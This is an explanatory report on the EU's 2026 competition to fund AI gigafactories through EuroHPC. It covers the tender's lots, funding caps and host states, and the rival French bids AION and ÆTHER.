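# The EU's 2026 competition for AI gigafactory funding and the bids competing with France's AION

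## What an AI gigafactory is and how the competition began, 2025 to spring 2026

The European Union is holding a competition for public money to support up to seven AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running artificial intelligence. As of 6 December 2026, the tender is open, and the EU body that runs it, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), has not chosen any sites or published a shortlist. Bids for the larger sites are due on 30 December 2026, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Bids for the medium-size sites, the category the French consortium AION plans to enter, are due on 4 February 2027, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026).

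### AI factories, gigafactories and the H100-equivalent

The gigafactories follow a smaller programme of AI factories. An AI factory is a public supercomputing centre suited to AI work, with data, training and support staff, open to researchers, start-ups and small companies. There are 19 in 16 European countries, for an investment of €2.6 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of slides for prospective bidders. *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* (2025), an analysis by the Brussels think tank CEPS, puts their size at up to 25,000 advanced chips each. In *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the law behind the gigafactories, EU governments judged that this is enough mainly for middle-range models.

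The same law defines a gigafactory as a facility with enough capacity for the whole life of very large AI models, from development to large-scale inference (running a finished model for its users). The definition also includes storage, fast networks, secure cloud access, specialist support, and a sustainable supply of energy and water. It does not specify a number of chips, but according to the preamble, the next generation of models should need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories now have.

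In its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), EuroHPC JU turned the ratio into minimum capacities. The baseline is JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany with an estimated capacity of around 24,000 H100-equivalents. A medium-size site must have at least 75,000 H100-equivalents and a large one at least 100,000, slightly more than three and four times JUPITER's capacity. Both minimums apply to the finished facility; the first stage may be much smaller.

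An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. The tender uses this unit because bidders will install different chips, most of them newer and faster than the H100. EuroHPC told bidders that each type of chip would get a performance score, and that a bidder whose chip was missing from the published list would have to justify its own score for it. A bidder could therefore meet the minimum of 75,000 H100-equivalents with 25,000 chips if each scored three times as high as the H100. The specifications state that the H100 is only a benchmark and that EuroHPC expects the latest hardware on the market.

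The threshold used to be higher. In May 2025, EuroHPC's staff presented draft slides to its board, *AI Gigafactories* (EuroHPC JU, 2025), that described the gigafactories as going beyond 100,000 advanced processors. That October, the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung still understood the plan to mean at least 100,000 H100-equivalents per site. If that had remained the minimum, the medium-size category and the French bid in its present form would not exist.

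The law also allows a gigafactory to be spread over several sites in one or more countries. A single consortium must run the sites as one integrated system, very fast networks must link them, and at least one must reach full gigafactory scale by itself.

A gigafactory is larger than an AI factory, but for bidders the difference in cost probably matters more. EuroHPC puts the cost of a single gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more, well above what the EU and its partners have put into all 19 AI factories together. EuroHPC therefore expects industry to build the sites, run them and carry most of the risk.

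### EuroHPC and the purchase of computing time

EuroHPC has existed since 2018 and is based in Luxembourg. It pools EU and national money to buy and run supercomputers, 12 so far according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Its Governing Board consists of the European Commission (the EU's executive), 38 participating states, and three private members.

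Only the participating states that are EU members have a say over gigafactories. For the decision to select a consortium, Regulation 2026/150 gives those states half of the votes and the EU itself the other half. A selection passes only if the EU votes for it together with at least 55% of those member states, representing at least 65% of their combined population, so neither the Commission nor a group of large countries can choose a winner alone.

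Before the vote, a panel of independent experts evaluates the bids, and a financial institution examines the business plans. In undated answers from before the call, EuroHPC JU told governments that member states would have no role in the evaluation and selection. This seems to conflict with the law, under which the board selects the bids with the experts' support. Most likely, governments must keep out of the scoring and then vote on the resulting ranking. It is unclear how free they would feel to reject it.

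EuroHPC's draft of May 2025 foresaw grants of up to 35% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, with a guaranteed purchase of computing time as one of the "other options". National governments replaced the grants with purchases of computing time when they negotiated the law in the second half of 2025. They rewrote the procurement rules to comply with the EU's Financial Regulation, which governs how EU bodies spend the EU budget, and modelled them on existing practice for EuroHPC's supercomputers. EuroHPC and the participating states now sign a joint procurement agreement and then buy computing time together, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) explains.

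The final law still allowed both routes. The EU could cover up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure or commit to buying computing time of the same value, and in either case one or more states had to contribute at least as much. If the EU and the states each contributed 17%, the total would be 34%, almost exactly the ceiling in the 2025 draft. In answers given before the call, EuroHPC promised that bidders could choose either route and that evaluators would treat the two equally, but by July 2026 the purchase of computing time was the only option left.

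EuroHPC justifies this form of support by arguing that projects of this size have to survive in the market. It says public authorities should only act as an "anchor customer", a large early buyer whose long contract reduces the risk for other investors. A winning consortium has up to 18 months from signature to get its first stage working. EuroHPC then audits the site, after which public payments run for five years at a price fixed in advance.

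A purchase contract is safer for taxpayers than a grant, because they pay nothing if a site never opens and get computing time for their money if it does. It is harder for bidders, because a grant would give them cash when they have to buy chips, whereas a purchase contract only promises income, which they must persuade banks and investors to lend against.

### The 2025 announcement and the expressions of interest

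The Commission announced the plan in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €20 billion for up to five gigafactories, according to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*. Bertelsmann Stiftung described the €20 billion as a dedicated fund that would cover about a third of each site's capital cost. In April the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, a broader strategy centred on the gigafactories, and EuroHPC invited companies to express interest by 20 June.

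Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, reported 76 expressions of interest from 16 member states, covering 60 sites, according to Newsio's *Europe sets its sights on multi billion euro gigawatt factories* (2025). Later official counts, including the one on the European Commission's *AI gigafactories* page, give 77, with the same number of countries and sites. In November 2026, Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had expected only four or five participants. Companies had proposed sites in Germany, Italy, France, Poland, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Greece, Portugal and Spain, among other countries, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

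Virkkunen also said that the companies were together ready to invest more than €230 billion, but that not all of the projects would materialise, according to Newswav's *Most interest in AI gigafactory builds is European, Commission says*. That averages about €3 billion for each of the 76 proposals, the bottom of the €3–5 billion range that EU governments were using for a single gigafactory later that year. The total was therefore large mainly because there were so many proposals. It reflected what companies would like to build if the conditions suited them, before they knew what the conditions would be.

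Expressions of interest were not binding. EuroHPC told its board that it hoped to use this exploratory phase to gather project ideas, find possible partners and get a first look at technical and financial feasibility. Officials would then screen the proposals and meet the consortia, together with the European Investment Bank (EIB, the EU's own lender) and the governments concerned, and develop only the promising ideas. Companies that responded had no duty to bid later, and their governments had no duty to pay. Responding also gave companies no priority in the tender of July 2026, which is an open procedure in which newcomers can bid on equal terms.

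Regulation 2026/150 uses the phrase "call for expression of interest" for the formal competition too, but the 77 proposals of 2025 are not bids in that competition. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission had since encouraged the interested parties to join forces, so there should be far fewer bids.

In December 2025 the Commission and the EIB signed an agreement for the bank to advise the groups on turning their proposals into projects that lenders could finance, in time for the formal call in 2026. According to Digital Watch, the bank might also co-finance some of the projects. EuroHPC's draft of May 2025 had outlined a larger role for the bank, with loans from the EIB and equity from its sister institution, the European Investment Fund, through intermediary funds. The advice mattered because the public contribution would now come as a series of later payments, which made a consortium's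 ability to borrow almost a requirement for building anything.

### Regulation 2026/150 and the commitment of the host state

EuroHPC could not have run the competition in 2025 because its founding law of 2021 did not cover gigafactories. The Commission proposed an amendment on 15 July 2025. The Council, in which national governments sit, worked on it through the autumn and adopted it on 16 January 2026 as Regulation 2026/150. With the usual twenty-day wait after publication, it would have entered into force on 9 February at the earliest. The Council warned in a note that this would leave states less time to raise their share, and the final text took effect on 20 January, the day after publication.

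Most of the rules on gigafactories are in a new Article 12b. It restricts them to EU member states, sets the 17% cap, and requires states to match the EU's money. The consortium covers the remaining investment and all running costs. The EU and the states receive computing time in proportion to what they pay, for at least five years. The EU's share is free for public bodies and for the innovation work of small and growing companies. EuroHPC can exclude companies from outside the participating states if their presence would harm the EU's strategic interests or security. Each site also has a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that fund the site. Operators need its approval before they change the site's ultimate ownership or strategic purpose.

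The fourth paragraph has shaped the contest most. It requires a consortium to have an explicit commitment from the member state that would host the gigafactory to finance that state's share if the site wins. The state must give this commitment to EuroHPC before the call opens.

What such a commitment binds a government to is narrower than it sounds in some respects and wider in others. EuroHPC's answers from before the call explain the mechanics:

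- If a site on its territory wins, the state must pay, wherever in the country the site is. It may set a maximum amount in advance.
- If no site on its territory wins, the commitment lapses and no money moves. The state may then buy computing time from a winner elsewhere, but it has no obligation to.
- In a project that spans several countries, each host state answers only for the site on its own soil.
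- The commitment goes to the country's participation and not to a favoured consortium. EuroHPC told governments not to discuss the content of future bids with particular groups, and warned them against limiting their commitment to single-country projects.

The last rule comes from EU law on State aid, which limits the help governments may give individual companies. If a government can steer its money towards a chosen consortium, the support starts to resemble State aid from that government. EuroHPC wanted governments to be separate enough from the consortia for the payments to count as an ordinary purchase. A French commitment therefore supports whichever consortium wins with a site in France, whether AION or a rival.

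### Why the call slipped to July 2026

In May 2025, EuroHPC expected to open the formal call in the last quarter of that year. It then told governments the call would open in "February 2026 or later", and a page on the Commission's website later gave the date as summer. The call opened on 30 July 2026, more than half a year behind the original plan, as the Czech business daily e15 noted in *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*.

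The call was delayed partly because it depended on the joint procurement agreement, which in turn depended on the Regulation, and the Regulation came into force only on 20 January. EuroHPC thought it realistic to sign the agreement in February, just before the launch. National funding was a harder problem. Under Article 12b, governments were asked to promise hundreds of millions of euros when many had already passed their 2026 budgets and none could know whether a site on their territory would win.

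Industry complained about exactly this. On 2 March 2026 the European AI Forum, an association that speaks for more than 3,000 AI companies, wrote to EuroHPC's Governing Board and the Commission. In the letter, European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), it argued that a rigid timetable would reduce the number of participating states, above all among those whose 2026 budgets were closed. It asked that governments be free to pay in stages, as construction or commercial use progressed. (The letter also pressed EuroHPC to exclude consortia in which large non-European cloud companies hold a dominant position.)

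The forum's second financial complaint concerned the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund, from which several governments hoped to draw their share of the funding. The fund's rules required states to contract the money by June 2026 and spend it by August, which the forum called incompatible with projects of this complexity. The letter was only partly right, because Regulation 2026/150 already provided a way round the deadline. A state that irrevocably transferred its recovery money to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026 would count as having met it, even if no winner had been chosen. If the state's site then lost, EuroHPC would put the money into that site anyway or into another AI or quantum project in the state's recovery plan. But the government had to commit the money before it knew which project it would fund, and when the call opened, only a month remained to make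 the transfer.

EuroHPC had meanwhile softened the rule on commitments. At first, it allowed only states that had not finished adopting their 2026 budgets to make a provisional commitment, which they had to confirm six weeks before bids closed. On 16 June 2026, at an online information session for companies, EuroHPC said that all state pledges would be indicative when the call opened and become binding six weeks before the closing date. This is a generous reading of a law that requires an explicit commitment before the launch, but EuroHPC probably could not otherwise have opened the call that summer with a reasonable number of countries taking part.

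At the session, bidders learned most of the outline that the July documents later confirmed. There would be one tender with two size categories, and each state would have to choose one to support. Public payments would begin only after EuroHPC had accepted a site's first stage, which partly met the AI Forum's wish for payment in stages. Most of the EU's money would depend on the next long-term EU budget. EuroHPC expected to publish the call in early July, keep it open for about 15 weeks, and sign contracts five or six months after the launch. It described all these details as preliminary and non-binding, and the early July date was the first to change.

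The funding has also changed since February 2025. The call offers up to €10 billion of EU and national money, which e15 described as half of the €20 billion once planned. The comparison is loose because the earlier scheme was to combine grants with loans, guarantees and equity, whereas the new money will be spent entirely on buying computing time, and the Commission hopes private investors will add another €20 billion or more. Even so, the public money now has to cover as many as seven sites instead of the five originally planned.

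When the call opened, EuroHPC set the closing date at 12 November 2026. Governments had until 1 October, six weeks earlier, to turn their indicative pledges into binding ones. Several could not, and in November EuroHPC gave the medium-size category until February so that states could finish their budgets.

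## The French bids, May to July 2026

On 20 May 2026, eight French companies announced that they would seek one of the gigafactories for France under the name AION. They could not yet apply, because the call would not open for another ten weeks and EuroHPC had not published its terms. The Next Web's *French companies bid $10bn for one of the EU's five planned AI*, which retold a Bloomberg story, reported that the group had "bid roughly $10bn", but that sum was the project's estimated cost.

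### AION's members

EDF (2026) published the group's joint press release, which lists the founders:

- Ardian, an investment firm
- Artefact, a data and AI consultancy
- Bull, a maker of supercomputers
- Capgemini, an IT services group
- EDF, the state-owned electricity company
- Iliad and Orange, two telecoms groups
- Scaleway, Iliad's cloud subsidiary

Scaleway started the project. It announced in 2025 that it wanted to assemble a French consortium and presented the other founders a year later, according to ChannelNews' *Scaleway embarque Ardian, Orange, EDF, Capgemini, Artefact et Bull dans son projet*.

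The release also names 19 partners. They include the chip designers SiPearl and VSORA, the quantum computing company Quandela, the AI laboratory Kyutai, and Hugging Face, which runs a large library of open AI models. Others, such as the bank Crédit Agricole, would mainly be customers. Two are public bodies, the research institute Inria and the state supercomputing agency GENCI. Maddyness (2026) reported that Bull's chief executive, Emmanuel Le Roux, spoke of a first batch of 28 companies. That figure almost certainly includes the founders, though some accounts give it as the number of partners. The founders and partners in the release add up to 27 names.

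Two of the best-known French companies in the field, the large cloud provider OVHcloud and the AI developer Mistral, stayed out. Mistral, France's leading developer of AI models, had recently raised €830 million for its own data centre south of Paris, according to LeMagIT's *Gigafactories IA en Europe*. Scaleway's chief executive, Damien Lucas, said talks with Mistral were under way. Mistral matters more to AION than most other possible partners because few other European companies train models large enough to use much of a gigafactory's capacity.

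### What AION plans to build

AION wants to start with about 100 megawatts (MW) of electrical capacity and eventually reach 1,000 MW. Lucas told Reuters that the full project would effectively double France's computing capacity.

The estimated cost of €10 billion is harder to interpret because reports attach it to different capacities. LeMagIT and ChannelNews give it as the approximate price of the full gigawatt, or €10 million per megawatt. The Next Web, following Bloomberg, gives a similar sum for a 200 MW site with more than 288,000 H100-equivalents, or about $50 million per megawatt. The lower figure matches another project near Paris, where Ardian and the data centre operator Verne plan to spend €5 billion on a 500 MW campus. That figure probably covers buildings, power and cooling but few of the chips. The higher figure is more plausible for a site full of the latest hardware. If that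 figure is right, €10 billion would pay for about 200 MW, and the full gigawatt would cost several times more.

Bloomberg's figures imply roughly 1,440 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so a first stage of 100 MW would hold about 144,000. That is nearly twice the tender's minimum for a finished medium-size site and more than the minimum for a large one. AION still has to compete in the medium-size category because France chose to support that category.

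LeMagIT expected AION to combine several data centres in France, including some of Orange's and Verne's and probably one that OpCore, Iliad's data centre company, is planning at Montereau, south-east of Paris. EDF has also been offering data centre developers some of its old industrial sites, which already have grid connections. One of AION's data centres would have to meet the tender's minimum by itself, which takes about 52 MW by Bloomberg's ratio. A large campus could easily supply that. Timing may be the greater difficulty, because Ardian and Verne plan to have the first 200 MW of their campus ready by 2030, but a winner that signs in 2027 must open its first stage within 18 months.

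AION does not want to depend on one chip supplier. Iliad's chief executive, Thomas Reynaud, promised the best processors available, which in practice means buying from Nvidia and its American competitor AMD. He said other members would help diversify. Le Roux argued that a gigafactory should also give European chip start-ups their first large customer, since every chipmaker begins with public orders.

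### What AION's backers expected from public funds

Benoît Gaillochet, Ardian's head of infrastructure investment in Europe, said in the Reuters report that the project "could cost the equivalent of half of the EU's new fund", meaning the €20 billion then under discussion. He was comparing the project's €10 billion cost with the size of the fund. He expected to pay for the project with private investment, bank loans and some EU money. Other outlets repeated the remark loosely. Techzine, for example, wrote that the project could account for about half of the fund, which reads as if AION hoped to receive €10 billion from Brussels.

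Reynaud expected much less. According to Maddyness, he told the press conference that AION wanted public orders rather than subsidies, and he hoped for "several hundred million euros" from the Commission and the French government together. Iliad was prepared to put in €4 billion.

The funding offered in the July call was close to the bottom of Reynaud's range. Agence Europe reported that a medium-size site could receive up to €100 million from the EU in the first phase and up to €400 million in the second. With France's own €100 million, AION could receive at most €200 million in the first phase, or 2% of its estimated cost. If the second phase goes ahead and France matches the EU's money again, the total could reach €1 billion, but neither the EU nor France has committed the second-phase money.

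LeMagIT had also reported in the spring that public orders might make up as much as 35% of the gigafactory's activity. This seems to be a misunderstanding, because the legal limit is a share of the cost of computing equipment. Public customers could account for a much smaller share of sales.

### ÆTHER and the Strasbourg sites

AION has a French rival, a consortium named ÆTHER. On 8 July 2026, three weeks before the call opened, ÆTHER presented its members and announced that it too would apply. 2CRSi, a server manufacturer based in Strasbourg, had already submitted the project to the EU's call for expressions of interest in 2025 (2CRSi, 2025).

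OUTSCALE's *ÆTHER Consortium* lists ÆTHER's twelve members. 2CRSi, SiPearl and the chip company Axelera AI would supply the hardware. Outscale, the cloud business of the software group Dassault Systèmes, and Viridien, which runs supercomputers for geological work, would supply cloud services and expertise in running large systems. The other seven are energy, property, engineering and construction firms: ÉS (Strasbourg's electricity company), Socomec, Haffner Energy, Equans, Demathieu Bard, Nhood and Projex.

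The consortium is negotiating to buy two industrial sites near Strasbourg, according to SiPearl (2026). The first already has the necessary permits and infrastructure, and would open in 2027 if ÆTHER completed the purchase by the end of October 2026. The second would open a few months later, with a purchase deadline at the end of December. The October deadline has passed, and it is unclear whether ÆTHER completed the first purchase.

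ÆTHER's sites would together start with 42 MW and add 40 MW within a year of opening. The project aims for more than 400 MW in the long term, if the French grid operator RTE can supply it. At the ratio Bloomberg gave for AION, 42 MW would power about 60,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a first stage. To meet the final minimum, ÆTHER would have to put about 52 of the first 82 MW at one site or wait for a larger grid connection. It has published no cost estimate, and its founding members include no bank or investment fund, a serious gap for a project that has to borrow against future income.

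ÆTHER's main distinction is its plan to combine SiPearl's processors and Axelera's AI accelerators in 2CRSi's servers, so that European companies design most of the system. However, SiPearl did not plan to release its first processor, Rhea1, until the end of 2026. Harold pointed this out in *Europe's AI sovereignty dream gets a data center address* and added that assembling European parts is different from full technical independence. Rhea1 is a general-purpose processor, and Axelera describes its products as built for inference, but a gigafactory must also train very large models. ÆTHER would therefore probably need American chips for training, and 2CRSi is already a partner of Nvidia and AMD.

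### Companies in more than one bid

SiPearl and Equans belong to both French consortia, as founding members of ÆTHER and partners of AION, so both companies have a chance of work whichever consortium wins.

Some of AION's members have since made similar arrangements abroad. *Après la Finlande, le français Bull veut bâtir la première gigafactory IA* (Boero, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Bull signed a memorandum with the Czech operator ČRA to support a gigafactory in Czechia, after a similar move in Finland. Nokia, an AION partner, joined a Nordic-Baltic consortium in November. Supporting several bids is sensible for a company that sells equipment, since up to four medium-size sites can win, but it means that a founder and a partner of AION are also helping its direct competitors.

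AION was still competing. In October, TelecomTV's *Iliad's Scaleway bangs the digital sovereignty drum* quoted Scaleway on its part in the gigafactory project, and in mid-November TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* still listed Orange and Iliad as members of AION.

### The French state's €100 million

On 30 July, the day the call opened, France's economy ministry promised to buy €100 million of computing capacity from "the project" selected on French soil. LeMagIT's *Infrastructure d'IA* called the contribution timid, but France has to match the EU's money, and €100 million is exactly enough for a French winner to draw the full first-phase amount without help from other countries. A large site would have required twice as much, which may be why France chose the medium-size category.

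The computing time would go to public administrations, researchers and hospitals, according to Alliancy's *La France candidate pour accueillir une AI Gigafactory soutenue par l'Union européenne*. Clubic's *L'Union européenne veut sept gigafactories d'IA, la France répond et propose d'emblée* reported that David Amiel, the minister for public accounts, linked the purchase to a plan to give AI tools to a million public employees. The government also intended to look for partners among other member states, whose orders could add to its own.

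French outlets disagree on the timing of the purchase. Clubic says it will cover needs "by 2027", while Alliancy says it will start in 2027. Alliancy's version fits the tender better, because public payments begin only after EuroHPC has accepted a working first stage. Unless a winner builds unusually fast, most of the money will probably not be paid before 2028.

The pledge names no consortium, so AION and ÆTHER can both rely on it when they bid, but its wording provides for only one French winner. If both ranked among the best four, France would presumably have to find more money or leave one without its support. As well as competing with the foreign bids, the two are therefore competing with each other for the same €100 million.

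The French state has not publicly endorsed either bid, and EuroHPC's rules require governments to keep their distance from individual bidders. But AION's founders call themselves "Team France" and have obvious links to the state, which owns EDF, holds a stake in Orange and controls Inria and GENCI. ÆTHER has public support from the Grand Est region and the Strasbourg metropolitan authority, both of which may also become customers. Its hardware also fits what French officials were asking for in the spring. They wanted the gigafactories to test and scale up European technology instead of mainly increasing demand for Nvidia's chips, according to Digital Watch's *France pushes EU AI gigafactories to support European technology*.

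### OVHcloud and a possible third consortium

A third French bid is possible. In September 2026 OVHcloud's chief executive, Octave Klaba, ruled out joining either existing group. He wrote in OVHcloud's *AI Gigafactory* that his company could take part only through a new consortium of heavy users of AI chips, such as the search engine Qwant and the speech technology company Gladia. He had not decided whether to form one.

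Klaba objected mainly that the French projects were national. He thought France alone had too few customers to make a gigafactory profitable, and that it had to sell across Europe. He also objected to having to put all the chips at one address. The rule does not require that, although one site does have to be very large.

His third objection was that the public order was too small. The EU and France would together buy €200 million of computing over five years, or €40 million a year. Klaba estimated that an operator would have to spend at least €600 million on chips alone and, because chips lose value so quickly, would need sales of €300–400 million a year to break even. Public orders would cover only 10–15% of those sales, and the rest would have to come from other customers. CNA's *OVHcloud CEO says public commitment for EU AI gigafactories too small* reported the same figures.

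Klaba has a commercial interest in this argument, since OVHcloud sells computing capacity and would face a subsidised competitor. He told Reuters in October that 110 of his company's 250 MW of connected capacity were free for new customers, as CNA's *Half of OVHcloud capacity is available, AI model launching in early 2027* reported. His break-even point is also only an estimate. But the figure of €40 million a year follows directly from the published terms, and it applies to AION and ÆTHER as much as to OVHcloud. Whichever of them wins would need private customers for most of its capacity from the first year, unless the second phase brings much larger public orders.

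## The July 2026 call: site sizes, money and host countries

EuroHPC's call, opened on 30 July 2026, divides the public orders into two phases, and the EU has committed money only to the first. A winner starts with a fairly modest computing centre and expands it to full gigafactory size later if the next EU budget pays for more orders. EuroHPC gave bidders for the medium-size sites more time on 5 November but confirmed that the content of the published documents had not changed, so the sizes and sums from July still apply.

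### Two lots and two phases

The tender has two categories, Lot 1 for medium-size sites and Lot 2 for large ones. In the tender specifications, EuroHPC JU set these terms for each project:

| | Lot 1 (medium-size sites) | Lot 2 (large sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, Phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, Phase 2 (total) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
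| EU money, Phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money, Phase 2 (additional) | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| National money | at least as much as the EU's, in each phase | at least as much as the EU's, in each phase |
| Power for computing, Phase 1 (indicative) | 15–30 MW | 20–50 MW |
| Power for computing, Phase 2 (minimum) | 120 MW | 150 MW |

A medium-size site can therefore open at about the size of JUPITER, EuroHPC's baseline, but must then triple its capacity. If all seven projects went ahead at the minimum size, they would open with 220,000 H100-equivalents in total and finish with 600,000, 25 times JUPITER's capacity. Consortia may install as many chips as they like, but EU funding for a site cannot exceed the maximum for its lot.

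If 25,000 H100-equivalents need 15–30 MW, then 75,000 should need 45–90 MW, but EuroHPC asks for 120 MW. It may want room for growth beyond the minimum. Bidders can propose a lower figure but have to justify it.

The power requirement matters to both French consortia. Bloomberg's figures for AION imply about 1,440 H100-equivalents per megawatt, whereas EuroHPC's Phase 2 minimums imply 625. AION's first 100 MW could hold more than enough chips for a finished medium-size site and still fall short of the power requirement. AION wants to grow to 1,000 MW, so the shortfall should not be much of a problem. ÆTHER plans only 82 MW at its two Strasbourg sites within a year of opening. It would need either the larger grid connection it hopes to get from RTE or to persuade the evaluators that its chips need less power.

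A bid with too little power would probably lose points but not be disqualified. EuroHPC treats the number of chips as a condition of eligibility, but it assesses power capacity as part of a bid's quality.

### How the money adds up to €10 billion

In Phase 1, the EU would pay €100 million for each of four medium-size sites and €200 million for each of three large ones, a total of €1 billion. Phase 2 could add €400 million per medium-size site and €800 million per large one, or €4 billion. The EU would therefore contribute up to €5 billion, and equal contributions from the states would bring the total to as much as €10 billion.

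Of the €10 billion, €4 billion is for Lot 1 and €6 billion is for Lot 2. A copy of the EU's official tender notice in Patterno's *Artificial Intelligence Gigafactories* (2026), an entry in a commercial tender database, gives the same values. EuroHPC JU told companies in June that public buyers can spend at most €1 billion on each winner in Lot 1 and €2 billion on each winner in Lot 2 under the framework contract.

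Only the first €1 billion comes from the EU's current long-term budget, which ends in 2027. Before EuroHPC can spend the other €4 billion, the EU has to adopt its 2028–2034 budget, set up a successor to EuroHPC, and approve a work programme and the annual funds. Each consortium must also have met its obligations under the contract. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), a short note published on launch day, pointed out that little of the advertised €30 billion of investment was certain. The €1 billion of firm EU money is about 3% of that total, or 7% if the states match it.

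The €30 billion is €10 billion of public money plus the €20 billion or more that the Commission expects from private investors. Divided among seven sites, it comes to about €4.3 billion each, within EuroHPC's estimate of €4–5 billion.

For Phase 2, a bid must contain a binding plan for reaching the full number of chips, while the EU offers only an estimate of what it might pay. Consortia have some protection because the deadline for the expansion starts to run only once the additional funds are available. But they still have to secure land, grid capacity and possible lenders without knowing when the expansion will happen.

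### The cap of 17% of IT capital cost

The sums in the table are maximums. In each phase, the EU pays the listed sum or 17% of the project's IT capital cost, whichever is lower. At that rate, a medium-size site needs about €588 million of eligible spending to receive the full €100 million in Phase 1, and a large site needs about €1.18 billion to receive the full €200 million. If a medium-size site spent only €400 million, the EU would buy €68 million of computing time, and the host state would have to match only that amount.

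IT capital cost is broader than the price of the chips. It includes:

- processors, memory, storage and networks, with the one-off cost of a fibre link to an internet exchange
- racks, the cooling that the computers need and electrical equipment at the level of the racks
- the software needed to run the system and offer AI services on it

The building, general utilities, preparation of the site, running costs and VAT do not count.

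For a medium-size site that opens with exactly 25,000 H100-equivalents, €588 million is about €23,500 each. That seems realistic, since Octave Klaba of OVHcloud put the cost of the chips alone at €600 million or more, which would be just enough to draw the full €100 million.

The maximum for both phases together is much harder to reach. A consortium would need about €2.9 billion of eligible spending to receive €500 million in Lot 1, and €5.9 billion to receive €1 billion in Lot 2. These figures assume that the same equipment cannot count in both phases, which the specifications do not state but the 17% limit in the Regulation seems to imply. At the minimum sizes, reaching the maximum would require spending about €39,000 per H100-equivalent in Lot 1 and €59,000 in Lot 2. Bloomberg's figures for AION come to only about $35,000 per H100-equivalent, probably including buildings.

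A large site that stopped at 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore probably receive little more than half of its €1 billion. Receiving the full €1 billion requires €5.9 billion of computing equipment, which is more than the €4–5 billion EuroHPC estimates for an entire gigafactory. To draw the whole €5 billion, the seven winners would together have to spend €29 billion on eligible equipment, nearly as much as the advertised investment in the whole programme. The €10 billion is best read as an upper limit, which public spending will approach only if most winners build well beyond the minimum.

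AION has the opposite problem. If it really spends €10 billion, the 17% cap will hardly matter, because AION would reach the EU's fixed maximum of €500 million by spending less than a third of that sum on eligible equipment. EU funding would therefore cover at most 5% of its announced cost, or 10% with French matching. Because the maximum is fixed, the public share would fall further if AION spent more.

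Before the call, Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, noted that the EU and the host state would each cover 17% of the capital investment, leaving the consortium to pay the other 66% and all the running costs. He thought this looked more like a subsidy for private business than a traditional public resource. The older AI factories went to national supercomputing centres, with the EU and the states each paying half. His description fits a site near the minimum size, where public orders could equal a third of the equipment cost. It fits AION less well, since at most a tenth of its money would be public and the EU and France would receive computing time in return.

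The change from grants to purchases also made the money worth less to bidders. Before the call, EuroHPC JU told governments that it intended to increase the purchases to cover the consortium's cost of capital, so that they would be worth as much as an upfront payment. The July specifications limit the purchases to 17% without any such increase. Orders of €100 million would be worth about €68 million at signature to owners who pay 10% a year for capital, if the site opens 18 months later and payments are spread evenly over the following five years.

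### Hosting and contributing states

Eighteen EU members signed the joint procurement agreement. EuroHPC planned to list their commitments in an annex to the specifications, but in the version dated 28 July the annex was still blank. The countries appeared by lot in Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*, which calls the hosting states "participating countries":

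| | Hosting states | Contributing states |
|---|---|---|
| Lot 1 | Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Sweden |
| Lot 2 | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain | none named |

If each winner built in only one country and no country won twice, four of the five hosts in Lot 1 would get a site, compared with three of the five in Lot 2. By this crude measure, France chose the easier lot, although several groups may bid from the same country.

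EuroHPC JU seems to expect no more than one winner per country. It wrote in its launch statement that the seven gigafactories should be in at least seven member states. This was an expectation in a press release, but if EuroHPC holds to it, AION and ÆTHER could both win only if another winning project spanned more than one country. Portugal, for instance, has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain, as ECO reported in November. If that bid won, two hosts would share one of the three places in Lot 2.

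Contributing states, which don't offer a site, can buy computing time from a winner elsewhere, and several states can pool their money to match the EU's. EuroHPC gives the example of a large site for which one state pays €120 million and another €80 million. All eight contributing states are in Lot 1, and four of them are on the Baltic Sea, which probably makes them more likely partners for Finland, Denmark or Poland than for France. Lot 2 has no contributing states, so unless its hosts share a project, each must find €200 million for Phase 1 by itself and up to €800 million more for Phase 2.

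France announced in July that it would look for partners, but they could add little in the first phase, because France's €100 million already equals the EU's contribution to a medium-size site. If the states together offer more than the EU is paying, they must agree on how to reduce their combined contribution to match the EU's. They may instead buy more computing time, but everything above the EU's share comes under the rules on State aid. An order from Ireland or Croatia, for example, would either replace French money or need the kind of State aid clearance the procurement was designed to avoid. Partners would be far more useful in Phase 2, when a French winner might need up to €400 million of national money and France has not promised any.

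States must also exclude VAT from their contributions, so the French pledge fully matches the EU's €100 million only if it does not include the tax.

### The nine states that did not sign

Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia stayed out of the agreement. A state that makes no financial commitment takes no part in the joint procurement, as EuroHPC had warned governments before the call. The law also requires a commitment from the host state before the launch, so a consortium cannot expect public orders for a site in any of these nine countries.

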